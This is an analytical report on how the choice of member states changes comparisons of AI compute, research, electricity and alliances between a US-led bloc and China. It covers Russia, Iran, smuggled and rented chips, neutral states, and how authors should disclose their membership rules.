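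| Measure | What Israel adds by location | What Israel adds by owner |
|---|---|---|
| Installed compute, two known systems | About 11,000 H100-equivalents | None: Nvidia and Nebius own them |
| Networking for AI clusters | A large part of the design work behind $13 billion of annual sales | None of Nvidia's share |
| AI chip design | Part of the work on Trainium, and Gaudi | Hailo and other independent companies |
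| Research | Under 0.5% of papers, plus unpublished work in company laboratories | Universities and Israeli-owned companies only |

If AI strength is counted by owner, leaving Israel out of a bloc that includes the United States removes almost nothing, because the Israeli operations of Nvidia, Amazon and Intel are already in the American total. If it is counted by location, the bloc loses very little compute but a good deal of design work, which most comparisons do not measure.

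A disruption in Israel would also take longer to show than one in Taiwan. If fighting kept many Israeli engineers from work for months, factories elsewhere could keep making equipment from finished designs. The next generation of networks and chips would be delayed, though American companies could move some of the work to their other design centres.

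## Who should be counted on China's side?

Rhodium, Doshi, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues all compare their blocs with China alone, while ASPI has a ready-made group that combines China with Russia. The simplest defence of counting China alone is that its partners have almost no AI industry to add. Kiselev (2026) argues this about Russia in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*. The defence holds for compute and models but fails for electricity, where every bloc that leaves out India loses its lead once Russia's output is added to China's.

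An author can also ask whom China's side would include if the rule for the American side applied to both.

| Rule | American side | China's side under the same rule |
|---|---|---|
| Defence treaty | The other 31 NATO states, Japan, South Korea and others | North Korea |
| Regime type | Democracies | Autocracies, which for V-Dem include India, Singapore, Turkey and the UAE |
| US export controls | The 18 favoured countries of the 2025 rule | States under American arms embargoes, including Russia, Iran, North Korea and Haiti |
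| Signature or membership | Pax Silica | BRICS or the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, which both include India |

China's only mutual defence treaty is the one it signed with North Korea in 1961, so comparing US treaty allies with China alone is almost even-handed. Comparing Rhodium's list with China alone is less clearly so, because that list is based on strong incentives to align with the United States on supply chains. The same test applied to China would probably put Russia on its side, since Russia now gets most of its advanced chips through China.

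### Russia's AI industry

Russia makes no advanced chips, and its AI supercomputers date from before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, according to a Reuters report, *Kazakhstan boosts AI co-operation with Russia* (AsiaOne, 2026). Three machines at the technology company Yandex and the largest one at Sberbank, the state-owned bank that leads Russia's AI work, hold about 4,600 Nvidia A100 chips, or roughly 1,400 H100-equivalents. China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so these four machines would raise its total by less than 0.1 percent. Russia has other chips, including some smuggled ones, but it would need about 20,000 H100-equivalents to raise China's total by 1 percent.

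Announced speeds can overstate the power of new Russian machines. HSE University in Moscow plans to launch a cluster of more than 360 petaflops by the end of 2026. That figure is for 4-bit operations, which recent chips perform at least twice as fast as the 8-bit operations used in Epoch AI's conversion. The cluster is therefore equivalent to about 90 H100s.

Sanctions explain much of this. Russia's imports of AI chips and similar parts were 84 percent lower in 2024 than before the war, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis in To Vima's *Putin wanted AI supremacy*. China and Hong Kong supplied 92 percent of the remaining imports, up from 22 percent in 2021. Russian chip makers hope to produce 28-nanometre chips at home by 2030, many generations behind the 2-nanometre process TSMC already uses.

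A side's strength in AI models depends mainly on its best ones, so counting Russia does not strengthen China's side. The best Russian model ranked 25th in late 2025 on the Russian-language version of LM Arena, a site where users rate answers, and some leading Russian models are built on Chinese ones. Russia also adds little capital. Its AI companies raised about $30 million in venture funding in 2024, while OpenAI alone raised over $6 billion.

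Many of Russia's engineers already count toward the democratic bloc. Officials said that at least 100,000 IT specialists left Russia in 2022 and have not returned, and a former industry member told the Journal that 70 to 80 percent of the most talented AI workers have left. Kiselev cites Nebius, which the founder of Yandex set up in the Netherlands and which signed a multi-billion-dollar deal to supply Microsoft with computing power. If companies are counted by headquarters, Nebius belongs to any bloc that includes the EU.

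| Input | What Russia adds to China's side | Effect on the bloc's margin |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | About 1,400 H100-equivalents in four large machines | Negligible |
| Machine-learning research | At most 2.1 percent of highly cited papers, 2019–2023 | Could reverse a very close result |
| Models | Systems weaker than China's own | None |
| Capital | About $30 million of venture funding in 2024 | None |
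| Electricity | 1,190 TWh in 2025 | Reverses the bloc's lead if India is left out |

The research figure is the maximum possible for a country outside ASPI's top ten. Anything above 0.6 percent would erase the narrow lead that the United States and seven partners had in those data. But that lead mattered little, and China has since pulled further ahead.

### What Russia and China do together

Most AI cooperation between Russia and China consists of Russians using Chinese technology. At the start of 2025 Putin ordered the government and Sberbank to work with China on AI research. By August 2026 Russian businesses were quickly adopting Chinese models, which cost less and run on Russian hardware, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Businesses Turn to Chinese AI Models as Demand Surges* (2026). According to Sputnik's *报告：俄罗斯企业对中国人工智能模型的兴趣日益增长* (2026), the Valdai Club, a Moscow discussion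 forum, suggests that Russian developers could help Chinese AI products enter other post-Soviet markets, and that Russia could learn from China how to run AI on a mixture of different chips.

China seems less willing to share the chips themselves. German Gref, chief executive of the Russian bank Sberbank, went to China in May 2026 to discuss access to the most advanced chips, and a person who knew of the talks told Reuters they were inconclusive. A sale would move chips from China to Russia without changing the two countries' combined compute.

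Russia has more to offer in materials. It has roughly 40 percent of the world's capacity to enrich uranium for nuclear power stations, and it mines a similar share of the world's palladium, a metal used in electronics. Counting Russia on China's side would therefore make the democratic bloc's shortage of raw materials look worse, but it would not change Rhodium's verdict, because China already dominates the materials layer.

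Russia also has years of drone footage and other combat records from the war in Ukraine, which could help train military AI. China has fought no major war since 1979 and has nothing comparable of its own. None of the comparisons measures such data, which would be hard to do because armies keep most of it secret. If Russia's data is counted on China's side, Ukraine's data of the same kind is also relevant, but Ukraine is on neither Rhodium's list nor Doshi's.

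### Iran, Pakistan and North Korea

In machine-learning research, Iran adds more to China's side than Russia does. In ASPI's 2019–2023 data, adding Iran's share alone to China's was enough to put the democratic bloc with seven partners behind. In the newest edition of the data, The Strategist reports, Iran is in the top five in eight of 74 technologies, though few of them have much to do with AI. It is ahead of the United States in two, smart materials and biofuels, and has ranked third for a decade in the propulsion systems that let submarines stay submerged for weeks.

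Iran's AI industry is small relative to the number of papers it publishes. Kiselev recounts that local versions of Amazon and Uber flourished there in the 2010s, partly because sanctions kept foreign rivals out, until members of the elite seized the businesses. Counting Iran on China's side could therefore make a difference to the side's total of papers while adding almost nothing to its compute or models.

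Pakistan buys about four-fifths of its imported weapons from China, but it is also a "major non-NATO ally" of the United States and now has a defence agreement with Turkey. North Korea has a defence treaty with China but no known large AI cluster, and it can't legally buy the chips for one. Counting either country on China's side would make no visible difference to comparisons of compute or models.

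### Smuggled chips

The uncertainty about China's own compute is far larger than any compute Russia or Iran could add. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90 percent confidence that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000. At the upper end of that range, more than half of China's compute would be smuggled.

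Every smuggled chip has to leave a legal supply chain and reach a buyer in China, so the researchers made two estimates of the quantity smuggled, one from each end of that route.

- **Leaving the supply chain.** Indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025 allege the diversion of about 280,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up nine-tenths of this. One is an American indictment over $2.5 billion of servers from the manufacturer Supermicro. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, of which Nvidia located about 86,000. The researchers discount the allegations for error and for chips that may never have reached China, then scale the result up for smuggling that nobody noticed. The median is about 530,000.
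- **Reaching the buyer.** For 2024 the model assumes 38 to 150 sellers in China's grey market, each handling roughly 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It then adds something for buyers who arrange the smuggling themselves. The median is about 700,000.

The final figure of 660,000 combines the two estimates. Their agreement lends only limited support, because both draw on several of the same press reports. The first also depends heavily on the share of smuggling that investigators detect. The researchers' central guess is a quarter, by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but they allow for anything from 10 to 80 percent.

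Epoch AI's comparison of Chinese and Malaysian trade records does not depend on those guesses. If the $3.2 billion of servers missing from Malaysia's export records held as much computing power per dollar as those in the Supermicro case, they would amount to about 180,000 H100-equivalents, more than a quarter of the median. Some of the servers may be the same, so the two figures should not be added together.

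Individual shipments are much harder to trace. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group, found 50 shipments, worth only $13.4 million in total, that carried restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. It considers these a small part of the actual trade. India's place on the route complicates counting it in the democratic bloc, though nothing suggests that its government was involved.

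There is also evidence that smuggled or restricted chips are being used inside China. The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia* cites reporting by The Information that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, was using thousands of smuggled Blackwells, a recent generation of Nvidia chips. Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* reported in November 2026 that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwells in a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed's founder.

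### Rented chips

Chinese companies don't need to smuggle chips that they can rent abroad. Until late 2026 this was mostly legal, even when the data centre was in the United States, as Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, explains. Known examples include:

- **Malaysia:** 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, according to a Wall Street Journal story in The Online Citizen's *ByteDance deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia* (2026)
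- **Japan:** 15,000 B200s for Tencent, in a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud company
- **Indonesia:** about 2,300 Blackwells for INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up

These three come to roughly 130,000 H100-equivalents, at about 2.5 per chip. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts all rented compute at 1.03 million, about eight times as much, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. It adds up reported projects, mostly in Southeast Asia, and multiplies the total to account for undiscovered ones. The multiplier is a guess, and ChinaTalk calls this part of the count "the mother of all uncertainties".

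The same article estimates China's legal imports at 460,000 H100-equivalents and its domestically made chips at 904,000. The table starts with these figures and adds Epoch AI's smuggling figure, the rented chips and Russia's four machines. The last column assigns the remainder of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents to the bloc, which favors the bloc.

| Counted on China's side, end of 2025 | Adds, H100-equivalents | China's total | Bloc as a multiple of China |
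|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and home-made chips | 1.36 million | 1.36 million | 13.7 |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) | 2.02 million | 8.9 |
| Rented chips | 1.03 million (600,000 to 1.8 million) | 3.05 million | 5.6 |
| Russia's four large machines | 1,400 | 3.05 million | 5.6 |

Smuggled and rented chips together more than double China's compute and cut the bloc's lead by more than half. Russia's contribution is too small to change the rounded totals. If the smuggling and rental estimates were both at the top of their ranges, China would have 4.8 million H100-equivalents and the bloc about three times as much. A few chips may be counted as both smuggled and rented, for example if servers missing and presumed smuggled are still in Malaysia, where a Chinese customer is using them.

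A second estimate for ChinaTalk worked backwards from what China's models need for training and serving users, and also reached 2.8 million. This matches the total the first article reached with a lower smuggling figure of 452,000. The second estimate's author admits that both could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives a much wider range for the rented part, from 670,000 to 9 million. The lower figure is the total of reported rentals. The upper figure is all the compute that cloud companies could rent out after the American AI labs have taken theirs. If Chinese customers rented all 9 million, China's side would lead by about 11 million to 9 million. This is the only case in which any of these figures changes who is ahead in compute. King thinks the true figure is near the bottom of the range. It would be strange if Chinese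 companies were renting every available chip while the rest of the world's businesses rented none.

Chinese companies seem to do large-scale training on rented chips abroad, although ChinaTalk doubts that much of this is possible at a distance. In Caijing's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, people in the data centre industry say that many firms train their models abroad and serve users from weaker chips at home. In July 2026 a White House official, Michael Kratsios, said that the Chinese company Moonshot had used Nvidia GB300 chips in Thailand to train Kimi K3, then one of the strongest models with downloadable weights.

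Thailand and Japan are both US treaty allies. Counting compute by location under the treaty rule would therefore credit the bloc with the chips behind Tencent's deal and, if Kratsios is right, those behind Kimi K3. Counting by user would move these chips to China's total, changing the margin by twice their number.

Often nobody outside the companies involved knows who uses a data center. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* describes a campus in Johor, Malaysia, with about 584,000 H100-equivalents in October 2026, and the owner of the chips is unknown. That is almost as much computing power as the median estimate for all chip smuggling through 2025. A comparison depends more on whether this campus serves Chinese, American or Malaysian customers than on whether Russia, Iran and Pakistan are all counted on China's side.

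### Will China keep the rented chips?

On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule against such rentals. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the rule requires suppliers to have a licence for any data centre in the world above a certain size that serves companies headquartered in China or another state under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of a performance measure on which an H100 scores a little under 16,000, or about 760 H100s. INF Tech's cluster in Indonesia would be well above it. Data centres that already have such customers get 90 days from the rule's start to obtain a licence.

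Exporters also need licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports. Days earlier, AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported that Chinese firms were trying to rent more capacity abroad before Washington imposed restrictions.

If the rule worked perfectly, the rented row of the table would drop out of China's total and the bloc's lead would rise from 5.6 back to 8.9 times. It probably won't, because customers can rent through shell companies or spread their work over several data centres, as Tan pointed out before the rule existed, and the department may grant some licences. An author who includes rented compute should say whether the figure dates from before or after the rule took effect.

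### States with a foot in both camps

BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO) are the two best-known groups that include both China and Russia, but neither makes a usable list for China's side. BRICS reached ten members when Indonesia joined in January 2025: Brazil, Russia, India, China, South Africa, Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran, the UAE and Indonesia. Some lists add Saudi Arabia, which was invited but was slow to accept. The SCO reached ten members when Belarus joined in July 2024. The others are China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Iran, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan.

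Three of these states have also signed Pax Silica's founding declaration.

| State | BRICS | SCO | Pax Silica declaration | San Francisco Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Member | Member | Signed | Signed |
| UAE | Member | Dialogue partner | Signed | Signed |
| Kazakhstan | Partner country | Member | Signed | Not signed |

Membership in either group is weak evidence of siding with China. India and Pakistan, both SCO members, exchanged missile strikes in May 2025, and India has a border dispute with China. In July 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai. It invited all countries to join, so membership would also be weak evidence of alignment. A government could join to get help with cheap Chinese models and keep buying Nvidia's chips.

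An author can leave such a state out, divide its resources between the two sides, or count it on each side in turn and show both results. India's electricity shows how these choices differ. In this example, the bloc is the United States, the five allies that Carnegie names, and the EU.

| Treatment of India | Bloc, TWh | China's side, TWh | Bloc's margin, TWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 10,200 | 10,580 | −380 |
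| Half to each side | 11,240 | 11,620 | −380 |
| All in the bloc | 12,280 | 10,580 | +1,700 |
| All on China's side | 10,200 | 12,660 | −2,460 |

Splitting India's output evenly gives the same margin as leaving India out, because it adds the same amount to both sides. The bloc would need about 60 percent of India's output to lead if China got the rest, but only a fifth if China got none. Showing both extremes is more honest than picking a percentage, although the bottom row is far-fetched for India because nobody expects it to give its power stations' output to China.

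Splitting a country between the two sides makes more sense for compute, because an author can sometimes find out who uses a particular data centre. The UAE is the clearest case. According to The Decoder, Washington made the Emirati company G42 sell its stakes in Chinese companies, including ByteDance, to keep its access to Nvidia chips. That is a good reason to credit the G42 sites that Americans use to the democratic bloc, whatever the UAE does in BRICS.

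Kazakhstan is harder to classify. Freedom Holding, a large Kazakh financial company, is ordering up to 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. At the usual eight chips per server, 300 servers would hold about 6,000 H100-equivalents, four times as much as Russia's four large machines. Putin has signed a decree allowing Russian companies to use data centres abroad, after Ukrainian drones targeted those in Russia, and Kazakhstan's president told him that Sberbank and Yandex were welcome in the country. Freedom Holding's head gave up his Russian citizenship and cut business links with Russia in 2022, so these chips may never serve a Russian customer. But a count by location would put the whole cluster in the bloc because of Kazakhstan's signature.

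In *Courting the “compute neutrals”*, Seer and Tseng suggest classing Malaysia as a "compute neutral" that belongs to neither camp. Malaysia has hosted both American cloud companies and Chinese customers. In 2025 it distanced itself from a plan to use Huawei chips in a national AI project, then began requiring permits to send American chips on to other countries. Giving such states a separate column in a table of compute would be more informative than assigning them to a side, particularly since the Johor campus alone holds more H100-equivalents than Stargate UAE's first phase.

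## Do membership choices decide the strategic conclusion in advance?

Studies that add up a democratic bloc's resources usually end by recommending that its members work together. A sceptic can object that they assumed this from the start. The charge has four steps:

1. An author lists states that have reason to side with the United States.
2. The author adds up their resources in full, as if every member would put everything it has at the others' disposal.
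3. The total shows the bloc ahead of China, or much closer to it than the United States is alone.
4. The author recommends the cooperation that step 2 took for granted.

It isn't circular to add up the strength of states that don't yet act together and then argue that they should. "These states would outproduce China if they acted together" is a conditional, and anyone who wants to outproduce China can reasonably conclude from it that they should act together. The argument goes wrong if an author presents the total as strength the bloc already has, treats its size as evidence that the members will cooperate, or tries several membership lists and keeps the one with the most favorable total.

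Measurement and advocacy often appear in the same document because hardly anyone measures national strength for its own sake. In an interview with Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk, Doshi says that American intelligence agencies assess adversaries but have no authority to weigh American strengths and weaknesses against them. The Pentagon once had an office for these comparisons, known as net assessments, but had closed it by the time of the interview. That leaves much of the work to think tanks, which usually also want to change policy. Doshi adds that some people play up American weakness to serve a domestic agenda, and cites the trade war.

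### Testing the charge on Rhodium

Goujon and colleagues measure the G7+, which is also roughly the coalition they propose. They chose its members for their incentives to align with the United States, and they conclude that only a coalition can match China's scale. But the choice of members did not determine the scores in advance. The G7+ trails China in three of the eight layers, including raw materials, where it scores 0.3 to China's 3.0, which suggests that the list was not designed to make the G7+ win.

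However, almost any scores would have led to the same recommendation. The researchers want the bloc's members to protect their lead together where they have one, as in semiconductors, and to pool their demand and catch up where they trail, as in raw materials. Evidence that the members won't cooperate, or that cooperating would cost them too much, could count against a coalition, but market shares don't provide that evidence.

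Some of that evidence appears elsewhere in the same study. Rhodium gives the G7+ a slight edge in connectivity, but its members disagree on the basic question of how to use the upper part of the 6 GHz radio band. China has set that part aside for mobile networks, while the United States leaves the whole band to Wi-Fi. In 2025, countries across the EU signalled that they would follow China's choice, as did India and Brazil. Among major markets, only Canada, South Korea and Saudi Arabia sided with the United States, and Saudi Arabia isn't on the G7+ list.

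Chipmaking tools are another example. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress in August 2026, would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to restrict servicing of controlled machines in Chinese plants. If these allies' incentives to align were as strong as the membership rule implies, Washington would have less need to compel them.

### Testing it on Carnegie

Phillips-Robins and colleagues include India in their electricity total and leave out the Gulf states. Adding either would have put the bloc ahead of China. India, the UAE, Qatar and Saudi Arabia all fail the tests of regime type and defence treaties, so the authors chose between them by judging which partners are reliable. They defend that judgement on other grounds, including war and ties to China. This is reasonable, but the total can't be evidence for their view of India and the Gulf because it already depends on that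 view.

Most of their case would hold without the combined electricity total, because it also rests on customers' need for data centres nearby and on the political risk of building only in America, where legislators in Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma have proposed bills to block new ones. The authors also call for a "loose network" rather than full pooling, and its members would not need to agree on every part of AI policy.

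Members of the democratic bloc share an interest in staying ahead of China, but they also compete with one another for data-centre investment, which a bloc total hides. In a financial model that treats countries as rival sites for the same data centre, the United States ranks second of ten. It would rank first if its projects took nine months less, and fifth if they took a year longer. If Finland wins a data centre that would otherwise have gone to Texas, Finland gains and the bloc's total stays the same.

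### Reading the total as potential

The usual reply is that such totals describe what the bloc could do. Doshi, who calls the allied advantage entirely theoretical, told Schneider that making it real is the central task of American foreign policy. The proposals in Doshi's 2026 speech, as reported by the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, fit this reading because they assume the allies do not yet act as one. Doshi proposed that the United States start with small projects, such as a joint agreement to buy critical minerals, and write its commitments into law because a new president can easily reverse executive orders. Doshi also proposed that allies agree on an "economic Article 5", under which all of them would respond if China put economic pressure on one.

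Doshi also gives three reasons to think that strained alliances can recover:

- **The alternatives are worse**, for the United States and its partners alike. This explains why they might want a coalition, but not why they would manage to form one.
- **Alliances have survived shocks before**, such as France's withdrawal from NATO's unified command. But keeping a military alliance alive is a lower bar than pooling industries.
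- **Allies increasingly depend on American markets**, because China is buying less from them. This is the best evidence of the three, since companies respond to it without any government asking them to. American tariffs work against it, though.

Schneider says America and its friends will remain two to three times larger than China and its friends, assuming that the balance of alliances stays stable. Most totals leave out this condition.

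That assumption can be shaky, as it is for Canada, which appears on Rhodium's, Doshi's and Carnegie's lists. Browne (2026), in *The US needs ‘allied scale’ to counter China*, notes that Canada matched American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, steel and aluminium, and arrested a senior Huawei executive at Washington's request. By September 2026 it was in a tariff war with the United States and had opened its market to a limited number of Chinese electric cars. A Pew survey found that people in Canada, Australia, France and Britain trusted Xi Jinping more than Donald Trump. Browne finds that these countries are hedging but doesn't expect them to change sides, since they still need American technology and weapons and have their own disputes with China. A bloc total doesn't reflect this hedging, because it counts Canada in full both before and after the tariff war began.

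How much of a combined total is only potential depends on what it measures. In semiconductors, the members already cooperate through trade. Taiwanese plants use Dutch machines and Japanese chemicals to make American-designed chips. When Goujon and colleagues call the G7+ dominant in semiconductors, they are therefore describing a combined strength that already exists. Totals for GDP or electricity mostly add up resources that the members use separately, so the objection that they assume cooperation is much stronger.

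### Rhodium's two versions of 2035

Rhodium's pair of scenarios for 2035 goes further than a caveat, because in one of them the coalition fails.

In "Winning", the members stop trying to own every layer of technology. They specialise, accept that they depend on one another and open government purchasing to each other's companies. They impose higher tariffs on Chinese goods where they most need other suppliers, and another that takes effect automatically if China cuts off critical materials. In "Game Over", Washington relies on pressure and alienates its partners. Governments build national AI systems that are too small to be efficient, then quietly accept Chinese money and components for them. Export controls weaken, and by 2035 China can make chipmaking machines comparable to ASML's best.

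Goujon and colleagues don't take cooperation for granted. The bloc does much worse in the second scenario than in the first, and they write that harmonious policymaking across the G7+ "is not today's reality". They also name signs to watch for, such as how deeply companies tie themselves to Chinese partners.

But the scenarios can't show how much of the difference comes from cooperation, because many other things change too. In "Game Over", the US Congress also fails to reform energy permitting, American forces are overstretched in other regions, and China achieves technical breakthroughs. In "Winning", the United States fixes its permitting rules, which it could do without allies' help.

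The scenarios also leave out intermediate cases. If the United States, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands worked closely on chips while most of Europe hedged, the bloc might keep its lead in semiconductors but lose its lead in connectivity. A third scenario like this would show which members the coalition needs, and it seems at least as likely as either extreme.

Overall, the reply shows that Doshi and Rhodium's reasoning isn't circular. But it doesn't justify a headline that gives the total in the present tense when the condition appears only in a later paragraph, and it doesn't explain why a particular state is on the list.

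### Which policy does each list support?

| List | Policy that it tends to support | Question that it suits |
|---|---|---|
| United States alone | Building faster at home | What can Washington achieve with its own laws and money? |
| Treaty allies | Repairing alliances | What would the United States lose if its alliances decayed? |
| Democracies | Cooperation based on shared values | Under what kind of government will companies build and run AI? |
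| Pax Silica signatories | Supply-chain deals and Gulf investment | What can governments already working with Washington contribute? |
| Everyone outside China | Wide exports of American chips | How large a market could American companies sell to? |

Each list is legitimate for its own question. An author who uses one to answer another question may have chosen it for the result.

Comparing **the United States alone** with China can support opposite conclusions, and an author can reach either one by choosing the measure. The United States leads comfortably in compute, which suggests that it can manage without allies, but trails badly in electricity, which suggests an emergency at home. This comparison is still worth publishing every time because it requires no assumption about other countries' cooperation.

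A list of treaty allies suits an audit of alliances but is a poor basis for comparing chips. An author who adds Taiwan or India to the list should show the total with and without the addition.

A list of democracies makes sense when the subject is how governments will use AI. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that authoritarian governments are more likely to suppress dissent and hide failures, which would raise the risk of catastrophic accidents. Regime type is central to that argument but irrelevant to total electricity supply, since a power station in an autocracy can run the same chips.

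**Pax Silica signatories** chose to join, so the list doesn't depend on an author's guess about their sympathies. But Browne describes the initiative as an ad hoc project aimed at China's hold on rare earths, not part of a coordinated strategy. Counting all of the signatories' GDP or research implies a much broader partnership than the one they agreed to.

Counting **everyone outside China** produces the largest total but has the weakest justification. The list matches the logic of the American AI Export Program, which organises groups of US companies to sell complete AI systems abroad with government support, and it is a fair measure of that market. But treating the list as a bloc means counting customers as allies. Goujon and colleagues report that Huawei pursued deals to export small numbers of AI chips to the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Malaysia, and that these efforts fizzled under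 the threat of an American backlash. The buyers may have preferred to deal with both sides.

### Does commitment matter more than capability?

Phillips O'Brien, professor of strategic studies at the University of St Andrews, argues in the CSIS essay *Could Allies Decide the Future of the Indo-Pacific?* (2025) that a long war between the United States and China might depend more on allies' commitment than on their capability.

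If the allies' resources are simply added together, the American side is far stronger. Japan and South Korea together build at least as many ships as China, and the combined economies of Japan, Australia, South Korea and Taiwan would be the third largest in the world. But O'Brien writes that "just adding them together in theory is meaningless" unless an alliance structure coordinates them. At present each ally has its own ties to Washington and few obligations to the others. Japan has never said it would fight for Taiwan, and in 2023 Australia's deputy prime minister said Australia had "absolutely not" promised to.

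China's partners are much poorer than the democratic bloc's but may be more willing to help, judging by the war in Ukraine. North Korea gave Russia more artillery shells than Europe and the United States together gave Ukraine, and then sent soldiers. Iran supplied attack drones and later let Russia make them itself. Ukraine's supporters were far richer, but they limited what they sent and how Ukraine could use it.

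This evidence is about helping Russia. No partner has yet done anything similar for China, and O'Brien infers that Russia and North Korea would.

The argument also applies unevenly to AI. However willing Russia is to help China, it has hardly any AI chips to give. On the American side, much of the cooperation that AI needs is ordinary business. A Japanese company can sell chemicals to TSMC without its government promising to fight for another country, so in peacetime, counting allies in an AI total requires much less commitment from them than a war plan does.

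O'Brien asks whether, in a war, Japan and South Korea would turn themselves into a production base for the United States with China only a few hundred miles away. South Korea makes most of the stacked memory in AI chips, so whether the bloc could keep making those chips also depends on the answer.

### An audit of seven allies

In *Legacy or Liability?*, Chivvis, Zhu and colleagues (2025) rate Australia, Japan, the Philippines, South Korea, France, Germany and Britain on eight goals of American policy towards China. For each goal, they judge how important each ally is and, if it matters at all, how likely it is to help. The goals range from chip supply chains and critical minerals to bases for a war over Taiwan.

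Japan rates highest. It is very important for seven of the eight goals, and it is very likely to help with four of the eight and somewhat likely to help with the other four. Both Japan and Australia are very likely to help with critical minerals but only somewhat likely to help in a war over Taiwan. A state's commitment therefore varies by goal, so an author cannot apply a single level of commitment to every measure.

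The audit also covers the drawbacks of alliances, which a bloc total leaves out. Adding a state can't lower the total, but an alliance can draw the United States into a conflict. Chivvis and colleagues see little danger of this with Australia and more with the Philippines, which has clashed with China at sea. They also point out that each ally matters less as the network of allies becomes more resilient. A tenth ally may therefore add as much to the total as the first while being much less necessary.

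The ratings are meant to assess whether American defence commitments repay their costs, so they exclude India and Taiwan, to which the United States has made no such commitment. That is sound for an audit, but it leaves out two of the states whose membership matters most in AI comparisons.

### Weighting states by the chance that they cooperate

An author who accepts the point about commitment could multiply each state's resources by the chance that it will cooperate. In the example below, China has 88 units on an invented measure, the United States 60, Japan 30 and Australia 15. The ratings come from the audit, and the percentages are one possible reading of them.

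| What the allies must help with | Audit's rating of both | Chance assumed | Bloc's weighted total | Margin over China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing specified; counted in full | None | 100% | 105 | +17 |
| Critical minerals | Very likely | 90% | 100.5 | +12.5 |
| A war over Taiwan | Somewhat likely | 75% | 93.75 | +5.75 |
| A war over Taiwan | Somewhat likely | 60% | 87 | −1 |

The last two rows use the same rating but put different sides ahead. This illustrates the main objection to weighting, which is that the weights are guesses and decimals make them look like measurements. Chivvis and colleagues call their assessments subjective by nature, and small inconsistencies support this. In their table, they rate Australia as somewhat likely to help keep advanced technology from China, but in their text they call it very likely.

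A weighted total can also mislead when the guesses are right. In the last row, the bloc trails by one unit on average but has a 60 percent chance of leading. Whether it leads depends entirely on Japan. The bloc has at least 90 units if Japan joins, with or without Australia, and at most 75 if Japan stays out. The total of 87 doesn't show this dependence, and it matches none of the possible outcomes.

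Allies also do not decide independently. If five partners each had a 20 percent chance of dropping out for unrelated reasons, the chance of all five dropping out would be about 1 in 3,000. But Trump has imposed tariffs on friends and foes alike, as Browne notes, so a single decision in Washington can push many allies away at once.

A safer approach is to calculate how much of the partners' resources the bloc needs to match China, because this requires no guess about anyone's intentions. The table uses totals from earlier sections and gives every partner the same weight.

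| Measure | List of partners | Share of the partners' total that the bloc needs |
|---|---|---|
| Located compute | Any | None |
| GDP at purchasing power parity | Doshi's | About 12% |
| Manufacturing | Doshi's | About 50% |
| Electricity | Doshi's | 72% |
| Electricity | Carnegie's named allies, the EU and India | 78% |
| Electricity | Rhodium's G7+ | 92% |
| Electricity | All treaty allies | 94% |

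A reader who thinks the allies would contribute only a quarter of their manufacturing output can reject the claim of a manufacturing lead without disputing the exact figures. The claim about GDP depends much less on the share that allies contribute, but GDP is also the hardest of these for a country to make available to an ally.

O'Brien's contrast between reluctant and willing partners applies to the same calculation. If Russia gives China full use of its electricity, the share the bloc needs from Doshi's partners rises from 72 to 86 percent.

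### What should a fair report publish?

Six items would let readers judge how much a result depends on its list of states. The example applies them to the treaty-ally total for electricity in 2025.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| The question | Do the United States and its treaty allies generate more electricity than China? |
| The membership rule | A mutual defence treaty in force, leaving out the 1947 pact with Latin America |
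| The list for both sides | The United States, the other 31 NATO states, Japan, South Korea, Australia, the Philippines and Thailand; on China's side, North Korea |
| The crediting rule | Electricity counts for the country that generates it |
| Results under rival lists | Bloc ahead of China by 370 TWh; ahead by 510 with Rhodium's list and 2,390 with Doshi's; behind by 380 with only Carnegie's named allies and the EU; behind by 820 if Russia counts with China |
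| The pivotal states | Japan, Canada, South Korea, France and Germany, each of which generates more than 370 TWh; Turkey too, if Hong Kong counts with China |

The example omits North Korea's small output, but a published version should include it because the rule does. It should also give the result for the United States alone and the share of allied output the bloc needs to draw level.

These disclosures take little space. Phillips-Robins and colleagues tell readers to contact them for the exact countries behind their chart of allied strength, but one line per dataset would have been enough to list them. The order of work matters more than the length of the disclosure, because an author who writes down the question, the membership rule, both lists and the crediting rule before adding anything up can't pick members by their effect on the total.
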